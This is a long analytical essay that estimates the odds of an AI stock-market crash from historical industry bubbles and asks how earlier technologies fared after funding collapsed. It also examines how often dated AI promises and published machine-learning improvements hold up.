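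The 73% is not the chance that AI shares will crash, because Sorescu and colleagues used a statistical test for a rapid rise and later decline, and the declines it counted could be smaller than 40%. They also chose only innovations already known to be major, which leaves out inventions that came to nothing. Investors who held the shares from the start of a bubble to its end still beat the market, so the decline in a typical bubble in this sample erased only part of the earlier gains.

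### Could a boom and crash be rational?

Economists usually split a share price P into two parts, P = F + B. F is the value of the company's expected future profits, discounted for time and risk. B is the bubble, the amount buyers pay above F. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the ways of measuring B and applies them to AI. Nobody observes F, so if a price looks too high, investors may have overpaid or the analyst may have underestimated the profits.

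Some statistical tests avoid estimating F by looking for a pattern in prices. One common type checks whether price changes get larger as the price rises, as if past gains were causing new ones. But a young company with rapidly growing profits produces the same pattern.

A bubble can persist even among people who know it is one. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return and the bubble accounts for $20 of a share's price. They will hold the share only if they expect the bubble part to average $22 next year. If there is a 25% chance that it vanishes, it must grow to about $29 when it survives, because 0.75 × 29.3 ≈ 22. These models usually assume a constant chance of bursting. Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance rose steeply with past gains, which counts against such models.

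Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, both finance professors, offer a different account, in which prices boom and crash even though nobody overpays. In a 2006 paper they argued that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. If a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, the dividend then grows at a rate g forever, and investors require a 10% return, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − g). At 5% growth it is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, so a sensible buyer pays the average, $31.25. Once the growth rate becomes clear, the price falls or rises by 60%. Half of such companies crash and the average return is zero, which is similar to the pattern in the 40 industries.

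In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, a new technology's success makes its shares riskier. While the technology is small, its setbacks hurt few people, and investors can reduce the risk by holding other shares. As the whole economy prepares to adopt it, a setback would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares. Good news then raises expected profits, but it also brings adoption closer, which raises the return investors demand. If the second effect is stronger, good news about the technology lowers share prices.

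Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption. In the simple version, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date, with no second chance. Suppose that date is tomorrow and 20 years remain in the model. If good news raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 60%, the expected wait drops from 12 years to 8, counting no adoption as a 20-year wait. This sudden drop raises risk, which can lower prices by more than the better profits raise them. When firms may adopt at any time, each piece of good news shortens the expected wait only a little, and prices rise all the way to adoption. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main settings and found no crash around the typical adoption date in any of them. They got a crash only with settings they consider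 implausible.

The dot-com crash supports the same conclusion. Under the 2009 mechanism, prices fall while profits are still improving, but the profitability of internet-era Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their shares. AI companies' profits and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, although adoption was already well under way. Greenwood and colleagues add that a gradual rise in risk should cause a gradual decline, whereas 17 of their 21 crashes included a single month with a loss of 20% or more.

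These objections don't refute the 2006 argument about uncertain growth. But that argument has trouble explaining why share issuance and rising volatility helped to predict poor returns, since rational buyers would already have allowed for such visible signs. Neither side's case settles whether past crashes were irrational. A forecaster doesn't need to answer that question to estimate the chance of a crash, because the 53% includes price falls whatever their cause.

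### Is AI in a bubble?

Wang and Chen think the question needs a separate answer for each layer of the industry. As of May 2026, their judgements are roughly as follows.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could bring them down |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | Few customers, double ordering, rival chips |
| Cloud platforms | Rich owners with existing business customers | Defensive spending that earns low returns |
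| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and grid connections | Overbuilding, debts that outlast the chips |
| AI laboratories | Fast adoption | High running costs, cheap rivals, opaque deals |
| Applications | Tools built into customers' daily work | Products that customers can easily replace |
| Start-ups | A small chance of a very large success | Valuations with little revenue behind them |

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", with the weakest support in application start-ups, highly valued private laboratories and speculative data centres. They base this on their interpretation of other people's evidence. They also propose a set of statistical tests for each layer but do not run them.

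The strongest argument for a bubble is based on how much revenue the buildings and chips must bring in. In Wang and Chen's formula, yearly AI revenue has to cover the investment divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus a return on the capital. Suppose a hypothetical data centre costs $100 billion, with running costs of $15 billion a year and a required return of 10%. If the equipment lasts five years, the data centre needs 20 + 15 + 10 = $45 billion of revenue a year. If it lasts three years, it needs about $58 billion. Nobody yet knows how long this generation of chips will stay worth running, and a two-year difference can make the same project look sound or hopeless.

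According to Fortune (2026), the venture investor Bill Gurley argued more simply that early gains draw in people who want to get rich too, and dozens of companies end up with spending they cannot sustain. In *AI’s double bubble trouble*, John Thornhill lists the IMF, the Bank of England and three large banks among those warning that valuations had reached heights last seen in the dot-com years. Technology investors reply that an industrial bubble leaves useful things behind, unlike a purely financial one. Thornhill suspects that both kinds are under way.

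The best argument against a bubble is that AI is bringing in revenue. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of early 2026 was $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres. The journalist Derek Thompson cites the payments company Stripe, which has never seen a generation of companies grow revenue as fast as AI companies are now. He describes this as a rare exception to the usual pattern, in which investors build far ahead of income.

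Stripe's evidence is better than Nvidia's because Stripe sees what customers pay for AI products, whereas Nvidia's sales are mostly other companies' capital spending and would shrink if that spending did. But fast-growing revenue is weak evidence that a crash won't follow. Sales grew quickly in nearly all of the US run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied, including those that crashed. In their overseas sample, faster sales growth was associated with lower later returns. Revenue shows that AI is a real business, but few people who see a bubble deny that, and they object instead that the price is too high.

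For a portfolio of listed AI shares that passed both of Greenwood and colleagues' tests, a sensible starting estimate is about a one-in-two chance of a crash within two years. The estimate should be higher if the gain exceeded 150% or if many companies in the industry are issuing shares.

### When part of the fall has already happened

The 53% rate applies at the moment an industry qualifies. Once prices have started to fall, the relevant rate comes from only the industries that fell at least as far. Greenwood and colleagues list the largest fall of each of the 40 industries over the following two years, so readers can find the new rate by counting.

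| Fall from the peak so far | Industries that fell at least this far | Of those, crashed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 21 (53%) |
| 10% | 39 | 21 (54%) |
| 20% | 31 | 21 (68%) |
| 30% | 22 | 21 (95%) |

A 10% fall is almost no evidence of a coming crash, because 39 of the 40 industries had one. The 11.6% slide in chip shares in October 2026 therefore tells us little. A 20% fall raises the chance of a crash to about two in three. Prices would then have to drop by another quarter to reach the 40% fall that counts as a crash. The 95% at the bottom of the table depends on a single industry that avoided a crash, textiles in 1946, whose largest fall was 32%. No industry's largest fall was between 32% and 44%, but a sample of 40 is too small to show whether that gap is more than luck.

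The study's two-year window starts in the month an industry first qualified, and prices peaked more than a year after that month in only two of the 21 crashes. If AI shares qualified long ago, some of the risk behind the 53% has already passed. The table covers only share prices, so it excludes the two-quarter fall in venture funding.

### What the odds leave out

These studies all measure share prices, not whether the radios, computers or telephones went on improving, so the 53% chance of a crash is not an estimate of the chance that progress stops. Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed the price of American Bell Telephone shares from old Boston newspapers. The shares fell 49%, from $296 in March 1883 to $150 in the summer of 1884, but telephones worked no worse than before.

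The cause of a crash also affects what it means for the technology. If investors had simply been carried away, a crash would reveal little about AI. Under the 2006 argument, it would mean that profits will grow more slowly than investors had hoped, perhaps because competition has driven prices down while the systems keep improving. In the 2009 model, it would even be a sign that the technology had succeeded.

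The odds of a crash affect a forecast of AI capability only to the extent that a crash would slow progress. Suppose a crash would lower the chance of AI keeping its present pace by 20 percentage points. Raising the odds of a crash from 53% to 80% would then lower the overall forecast by 0.27 × 20, or about five points. If a crash would lower that chance by 60 points, the same change would lower the forecast by about 16. The size of this effect therefore matters more than the exact odds of a crash, and it cannot be estimated from share prices.

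## What happened to earlier technologies after the money left

How much a crash would slow AI depends on what happens to a technology when its funding runs out. The most popular answer is the hype cycle, a curve that the research and advisory company Gartner introduced in 1995. It shows public attention to a new technology rising steeply, collapsing, and then recovering as people learn what the technology is good for. People who expect AI to recover from a slump often have this curve in mind.

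### The hype cycle

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divided the curve into five stages:

- Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws attention, usually before anyone has a usable product.
- Peak of inflated expectations: start-ups multiply while their products are still expensive and hard to use, until the first failures bring bad press.
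- Trough of disillusionment: the press loses interest, and many vendors merge or fail.
- Slope of enlightenment: better products appear and companies learn where the technology helps, though often fewer than 5% of potential customers use it when this stage begins.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of potential customers are on board.

The hype cycle curve tracks visibility, not money or performance. It also gives no useful deadline. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for the fastest technologies to pass through the cycle, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for the slowest, which they said included AI.

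In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany checked how well the predictions in Gartner's yearly charts had held up. His firm, Icon Ventures, summed up the result as "Not that well." About 50 of the more than 200 technologies on the charts appeared for only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as drawn. Speech recognition looked almost ready on the first chart, in 1995, but took decades longer.

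The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never climb out, so a technology already there would have about a 40% chance of recovering. If both figures describe the same technologies, half of them fell into the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4), with 20% of all the technologies recovering and 30% not.

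*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a contrary result from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja, in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages before winning wide acceptance. Such different results suggest that the findings depend on who chose the technologies and who judged their stages.

A list drawn up by analysts is a weak sample. Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology belongs on the hype cycle curve, and in the early stages they go mainly by how much hype surrounds it. Anyone who takes those positions as data will tend to find the curve, because the analysts used it to assign them. Technologies also get onto the list because people are talking about them, and anything chosen at a moment of unusual attention will probably get less attention later, whether or not it works. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir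 and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies.

The hype cycle also allows so many exceptions that almost any history fits it. Linden and Fenn described "phoenix" technologies, which go through the cycle repeatedly, "ghosts", which work but attract too few users, and others that die before reaching the plateau. Video on demand was one of the ghosts in 2003, four years before Netflix began streaming. Text messaging skipped both the peak and the trough.

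Generative AI shows that Gartner's hype curve has little to do with capability. Gartner's 2025 chart placed it in the trough of disillusionment (Goswami, *The AI Investment Cycle*, 2026). Companies were disappointed with their returns from AI, but METR's best time horizon has kept rising quickly since then. Gartner (2026) now reports that customers worry less about what the models can do and more about whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

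To learn whether technologies keep improving after the money leaves, a forecaster needs cases in which somebody measured both the money and the technology.

### Expert systems and the AI winter

AI has had one deep funding downturn, which began in the late 1980s. Expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists, had driven the boom before it. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts this history. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans, and boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold tools for building such systems. Two MIT spin-offs sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the programming language many AI researchers used.

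The US government also helped fund the boom. American researchers warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing, and in 1983 DARPA, the military's research agency, began a large programme called Strategic Computing. Its test case was a self-driving land vehicle.

Conference attendance is a rough proxy for funding over time. The annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence drew 5,334 people in 1986 and 1,379 in 1993, a fall of 74%. Those figures come from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of AI companies by the Chinese publication Dongcha Beating. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987. Cheaper general-purpose workstations replaced Lisp machines, and Symbolics, a leading Lisp machine maker, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Two years later a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000.

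Expert systems never regained their former prominence. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. DEC's XCON began with 480 rules, and by 1989 the company employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that. The same kind of program survived under other names, such as "business logic".

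Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of doubtful practicality and reached the market through start-ups close to universities. Databases became standard business equipment, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies. The two technologies came from similar laboratories at about the same time, so their different outcomes probably depended on what the products cost customers to run.

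AI research kept improving elsewhere. By 1984 IBM had a speech recogniser that could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful, according to *Between the Booms*, Haigh's sequel in Communications of the ACM. In 1996 the equipment maker NCR built handwriting recognition from Bell Labs into machines that read cheques. The recognition system used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. IBM and Bell Labs paid for much of this work, and IBM's speech group did not call its work AI, so the collapse of the AI label did the group little harm.

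Chess programs have the best-measured record of progress across these years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them since 1984 on the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points in a match. The best program in 1984 was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By 2006 the best was rated 2902 and had passed the top human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. With a gap of 1,271 points, the 1984 program could expect to score about one point in 1,500 games against the 2006 program.

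AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found mostly regular progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary gains, and the AI winter produced no visible pause. But the ratings reflect faster chips as well as better programs, and companies sold chess computers to hobbyists, whose demand did not depend on DARPA funding. The chess record shows that a slump in AI funding need not affect every kind of AI. It is weak evidence about a field whose progress depends on very large budgets.

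### Internet traffic and fibre after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than tenfold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko saw at the time that it was only doubling each year, as he told Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. At tenfold annual growth, traffic would have risen 100-fold in two years, but it rose about fourfold, so a network built for the forecast would have been 96% idle.

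Cable companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre in the US, and at the peak of the boom an estimated 85% to 95% of it was unused, according to Goswami. The Nasdaq index rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and those that survived lost at least 90% of their peak value.

Internet traffic kept growing at the same pace after the dot-com crash. Odlyzko estimated that US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 two years later, when share prices were near their lowest point. The losses helped the network's users, because by 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that new companies could build services that would have cost too much before the crash. Demand took about a decade to use up the spare fibre.

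Traffic measures how much a network is used, and it can grow without any technical advance. But here the crash resulted from a wrong forecast of traffic growth, and traffic kept growing at the same rate throughout the crash.

### Solar panels, DNA sequencing and self-driving cars

Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it, according to a 2016 study by Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan at MIT. Annual investment fell from about $5 billion in 2008 to about $2 billion in 2013. Solyndra, which made tube-shaped solar panels, went bankrupt in 2011 despite a $535 million federal loan guarantee.

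Solar power nevertheless became much cheaper. The investment bank Lazard put the average cost of electricity from large new solar plants at $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009, about $100 in 2013 and $40 in 2019. Part of the early fall came from a glut that led manufacturers to sell panels for little or no profit. The rest came from the growth of the industry making conventional silicon panels. German subsidies guaranteed buyers for the electricity, and Chinese banks and local governments helped finance the factories. Most of the new designs that venture investors had backed disappeared.

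Biotechnology had its own boom, driven by the race to read the human genome. Biotechnology companies raised more than $30 billion in 2000 and less than half as much the following year. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing ever since. Reading one human-sized genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $7 million in October 2007, so the cost halved roughly every 20 months while private money was scarce. Then a new generation of machines arrived, and the cost dropped from about $3 million in January 2008 to under $8,000 four years later. The institute had begun funding work on cheaper methods in 2004, before investors' enthusiasm returned.

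Self-driving cars are the most recent case and the closest to AI. Companies in the Dongcha Beating database raised $11.1 billion for them in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, after Cruise had lost more than $10 billion.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, kept going. Its cars had driven one million miles without anyone in the driver's seat by January 2023, about seven million by that October and 127 million by September 2025. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same places. The mileage grew about sevenfold in the worst year for funding. Mileage also depends on how many cars a company can afford, and Waymo's safety analysis needs outside checking.

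| Technology | Size of the boom | Depth of the fall | Technical measure before | Technical measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | 5,334 people at the main AI conference, 1986 | Down 74% by 1993 | No consistent series | No consistent series |
| Internet and fibre | Nasdaq up 572%, 1995–2000 | Down 78% by October 2002 | 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month, 2000 | 80,000–140,000 terabytes a month, 2002 |
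| Solar power | Over $25 billion of venture capital, 2006–11 | Yearly investment down about 60%, 2008–13 | $359 per megawatt-hour, 2009 | $40 per megawatt-hour, 2019 |
| DNA sequencing | Over $30 billion raised in 2000 | Down by more than half in 2001 | $95 million a genome, 2001 | $7 million a genome, 2007 |
| Self-driving cars | $11.1 billion raised in 2021 | Down 85% by 2023 | 1 million driverless miles, January 2023 | 127 million driverless miles, September 2025 |

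The blank cells for expert systems suggest a bias, because people keep measuring technologies that survive, so the cases with good data are mostly recoveries. Four improvements in five cases therefore do not imply an 80% base rate. The table also does not show how much faster the four would have improved if the money had stayed. It does show that private funding can fall by more than half while a technology progresses rapidly.

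Canals are an older example of a technology that did not recover. Builders dug many of them in the first half of the 19th century, but railways then made them redundant, even though people still needed to move goods. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts this history and warns that today's language models could become redundant too if something better replaces them.

### When money moves from one part of AI to another

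The Dongcha Beating study, published on 3 December 2026, examines how often money has left AI or one of its branches. It draws its companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange listings, lists of failed companies and research reports. Its database holds 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 4,899 sources. It also records founders' careers and companies' public promises, few of which were kept on time. The study divides the history of AI since 1956 into at least 15 themes, such as expert systems, computer vision and large language models.

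Funding totals by theme and year, in 2025 dollars, give 84 cases where a theme can be compared with the year before. In 14 of these, or one in six, funding fell by more than half. Companies making software that automates office routines raised $5.1 billion in 2021, then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. Funding for computer vision fell 67% after its peak in 2020, and funding for medical AI fell 75% after 2021.

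AI as a whole had no such year. Dongcha Beating used figures from Stanford University's AI Index, in which worldwide private investment in AI was $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest one-year fall since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. The researchers conclude that investors usually move their money from one kind of AI to another, and that money and people left the field at the same time only in the late 1980s.

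Funding has returned to some technologies. Self-driving companies raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, well above their 2021 peak. Funding for AI chip companies rose from $0.9 billion in 2023 to $15.4 billion over the same eleven months. The returning money went to fewer companies. In self-driving, the largest recipient's share of funding rose from 23% between 2016 and 2021 (Cruise) to 68% between 2024 and 2026 (Waymo).

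The one-in-six rate is the closest thing to a base rate for funding downturns in a single branch of AI, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose companies prominent enough to appear on lists, so small failures are probably missing. They also decided which theme each company belonged to, and when a company moves from "computer vision" to "applications", its funding moves too. The 84 comparisons are not independent, because higher interest rates hit many themes together in 2022. If they were independent, a theme would have about a 60% chance of at least one such fall in five years, since 1 − (5/6)^5 ≈ 0.60.

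The record for AI as a whole is also short, with only twelve year-to-year changes between 2013 and 2025, nearly all during a long expansion. Even if the true chance of a halving were 22% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve years. A slump could also last two or three years without funding falling by half in any one of them. The AI Index also leaves out the money companies raise after going public and much of the money from Chinese state funds.

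The largest difficulty is that frontier models now dominate total AI funding. By Dongcha Beating's count, companies that build them raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, while self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised $43 billion. If funding for frontier models halved, investors would have nowhere else in AI to move the $147 billion, since those three fields would have to raise more than four times as much to make up the difference. By contrast, investors could move $5 billion out of office automation without much effect on the industry.

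### What the recoveries had in common

Expert systems did not recover, and four conditions distinguish them fairly well from the technologies that did. In the recoveries, someone other than the original investors kept paying, the cost of each unit of output fell, the boom left useful equipment or knowledge behind, and people still wanted the product.

| Technology | Another payer | Falling unit cost | Reusable infrastructure | Remaining demand |
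|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | No, DARPA and companies cut back together | No, upkeep needed more staff | Little | Weak outside a few large companies |
| Internet | Subscribers and web companies | Yes | Fibre and the ducts that hold it | Yes, traffic doubled yearly |
| Solar power | German and Chinese public money | Yes | Factories | Yes, with subsidies |
| DNA sequencing | US government | Yes | Public genome data | Yes, from researchers |
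| Self-driving cars | Alphabet | Unclear | Road data, within surviving companies | Yes, where the service runs |

The conditions come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they can serve as a checklist but cannot give a probability. They also overlap, because falling costs create demand and demand attracts payers. Generative AI meets some of them more fully than others.

Generative AI has other funders, chiefly the large technology companies, whose capital spending already exceeds venture investment. But a second funder helps only if it stays when the first leaves, which DARPA did not do in the 1980s. Goswami cites a projection by the research firm CreditSights that capital spending at the largest cloud companies would take 94% of their operating cash flow, after dividends and share buybacks, in 2025–26. Companies that spend nearly all of their cash flow depend on lenders, and a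 crash would make lenders cautious too.

Governments paid for sequencing and solar power, but the US government has ruled out one way of helping AI. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, and President Trump's AI adviser said the same day that there would be no federal bailout.

Like Waymo, Google's AI laboratory has a rich parent that can fund it through several bad years. OpenAI, by contrast, had about $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and needed around $200 billion by 2030 to become profitable, which means growing 59% a year. Goswami compares laboratories like OpenAI with the telecoms operators that borrowed to lay fibre. A funding downturn would probably hurt these laboratories first, while research at the large technology companies continued.

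Generative AI most clearly meets the condition of falling unit costs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Solar panels, by comparison, have become about 20% cheaper each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Goswami adds that models with freely downloadable weights come close to the best ones at a fraction of the training cost. Cheaper models would help capability spread after a crash, but they would also make it harder for laboratories to recover their training costs, which could weaken the companies that pay for the next model.

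Experts disagree most about whether AI's infrastructure can be reused. Investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost heavily, but almost every line they paid for stayed in use. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that data centres for AI training may last only three to five years and that their specialised chips have few other uses. Many of these data centres are also far from their users. Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, compares data centres with expensive steel plants, because they produce something and do not open up markets as railways did. The historian Margaret O'Mara thinks they will be worth something to somebody. Goswami expects the infrastructure to outlast the companies that funded it.

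Distance is the weakest of these objections. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start answering.

The chips' short life is a more serious problem. Spare fibre could still be used after a decade without customers, but a chip left idle that long is worthless. Buildings and power connections last longer, so a later owner could reuse them with new chips, much as telecoms companies pulled new fibre through old ducts. For a few years after a crash, a laboratory that still had money could buy computing time very cheaply. Research would therefore benefit only briefly unless somebody kept paying for new chips.

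Demand for generative AI has grown well beyond the experimental stage. Goswami cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, and reports that half of software developers use coding assistants daily. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the US, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024. Cryptocurrency ventures are a poor comparison because, at their peak, they had perhaps $1,000 of speculative trading for every dollar of real economic activity.

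Other evidence points to idle capacity, like the unused fibre of 2000. Many companies use well under half of the AI chips they own. Technology companies are also building data centres for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on the assumption that demand for them will be very high. Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, although more than 60% expected to within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls.

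Gartner advises those companies to invest in monitoring, access controls and cost limits before they expand. DEC had a similar experience with XCON, which saved money but needed 59 people to maintain it and its sister systems. If each agent needs as much human attention, demand could level off even while the models improve. Coding assistants face less of this risk because many of their users are programmers who can check the work themselves.

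## How often announced breakthroughs and promises hold up

Companies that sell AI agents also make promises about what the agents will do next, and much of the demand they expect depends on those promises. Nobody has a single figure for how often such claims hold up. About one in ten dated promises about AI were met on time, while about six in ten of the most-cited medical findings from the 1990s held up when retested. A forecaster needs the rate for the kind of claim in question and needs to know how it was calculated.

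### Promises with a date

The largest count of dated AI promises, a Dongcha Beating study published on Huxiu, covers 239 predictions and promises with a target year, made by scientists, business leaders and governments. In the oldest, from 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

Of the 239 promises, 13 came true on time, five came true late, 17 came true in part and 89 have not come true. The researchers put the on-time rate at about 10%, apparently counting only these 124 promises, since 13 is 10.5% of 124 but only 5% of 239. The other 115 have no recorded outcome, presumably because they are not due yet, though the article does not confirm this. If some were already due and the researchers could not decide how to grade them, the 10% is less reliable than it looks.

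More generous scoring raises the rate only modestly, to 15% if late successes count, 19% if late and partial successes each earn half a point, and 28% if both earn full credit.

Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mainly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and the Optimus robot, and met five of them on time. Everyone else combined met eight. The article does not give the number of Musk's promises that had come due, so the success rate for the others can only be estimated as a range. It is 17% (8 of 46) if all 78 of his promises had come due, and 7% (8 of 119) if only the five he met had. If his promises came due at the same rate as the whole list, it is about 10%, close to the rate with Musk included.

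Self-driving cars account for 95 promises, and the researchers count six of those as fulfilled. Assuming the six include late successes, the comparable figure for all subjects is 18 of 124, or 15%. Without self-driving cars, it is between 10% (12 of 118) and 41% (12 of 29), depending on how many self-driving promises had come due. If they came due at the average rate, it is about 16%. So neither Musk nor self-driving cars clearly explains the low overall rate. Musk's promises are mostly about self-driving, so subtracting both groups would remove many promises twice. His 78 promises also concern only a few products, so they are not independent and the sample is effectively smaller than it looks.

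The five late successes took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised. The chess prediction took 3.9 times as long, so the researchers may have classed it differently. For the 89 unfulfilled promises, the median wait so far is 3.7 times the promised time. The researchers conclude that something the AI industry promises in three years may well take ten or more. That rule is risky for long-range promises, because the multiple grows fastest for short ones. A one-year promise made in 2022 has already taken four times as long as promised, while a ten-year promise made then is not due until 2032.

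The researchers also describe optimistic timetables as a way to raise money from investors before the technology is ready. A company's target date may therefore reflect what investors want to hear as much as what its engineers expect. Observers seem to make better predictions than the companies building the technology. By its own grading, the State of AI Report has a hit rate of 53%, though its team also chooses the questions.

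A missed deadline is also weak evidence about whether the technology will arrive. In 2017 General Motors said it would have driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but it didn't begin charging passengers in San Francisco until June 2022. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021 and shut its self-driving venture instead. Yet Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers every day. The 10% rate is a good starting point for forecasting whether a company will deliver by the date it gave, but a bad one for forecasting whether anyone will have the capability by 2030.

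### New methods in research papers

Machine learning papers usually claim that a new method beats the existing ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) suggests that this claim alone is weak evidence. SMOTE helps a program learn about rare cases by generating artificial examples of them, and researchers have proposed many improvements to it. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported their own as the best overall. When a later study included an earlier winner, the earlier winner always ranked below the new proposal. The one study that found no advantage over simple methods was also the only one with a test plan registered in advance.

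The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a finding is less likely to be true when studies are small, when researchers have more freedom in how they define and analyse results, when money is at stake and when many teams are pursuing the same result. Most of these conditions apply to AI research.

Testing several versions of an idea and publishing only the best can roughly halve the share of announced improvements that are real, as in this hypothetical case. Suppose researchers try 100 changes to an AI system, and ten of them help. A test that detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly approves 5% of useless changes would produce, on average, 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of the announced improvements would be real. If each team instead tests five versions of its idea and publishes the best, a useless change has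 a 1 − 0.95^5 = 23% chance of looking good at least once. That would produce about 10 true findings and 20 false ones, so only a third of the announced improvements would be real.

Auditors check claims of this kind by testing the new methods against older or simpler ones under the same conditions. The best-known audits are several years old. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) examined 18 papers from four leading conferences on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. All 18 used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Only seven could be reproduced, and simpler methods could often beat six of those, as Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*.

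*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019) then extended the audit to more papers published between 2015 and 2018. Conceptually simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could beat 11 of the 12 neural systems that could be reproduced. Recommender systems still worked, but the claim that neural networks had made them better did not hold up.

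Similar audits followed for the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to it in one shared setup and found that many did not improve results. Zhao, Lu and colleagues count about five of those changes as meaningful improvements in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026).

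Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and scored them on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They list 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified model, so they tested 19 changes. The unmodified model's scores varied by about 0.2 percentage points across three training runs with different random starting points. Judged against that variation, six changes helped, seven made no detectable difference and six did harm.

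With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass by luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a much stricter threshold, and only two of the six improvements passed. When they then trained larger models, with 3 billion parameters, one of the two broke down during training on all three attempts. The success rate was 6 of 19 (32%) at first, 2 of 19 (11%) after the stricter threshold, and 1 of 19 (5%) after the test on larger models.

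The two lower figures are probably too low. Five of the six improvements trained successfully at the larger size, and all five beat the unmodified model by more than 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger unmodified model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all five look better than they were. But the smallest lead was more than four times the variation measured at the smaller size, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Counting those five gives 26%. Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings for every change, which puts methods that need their own settings at a disadvantage, and some changes may help only in much larger models.

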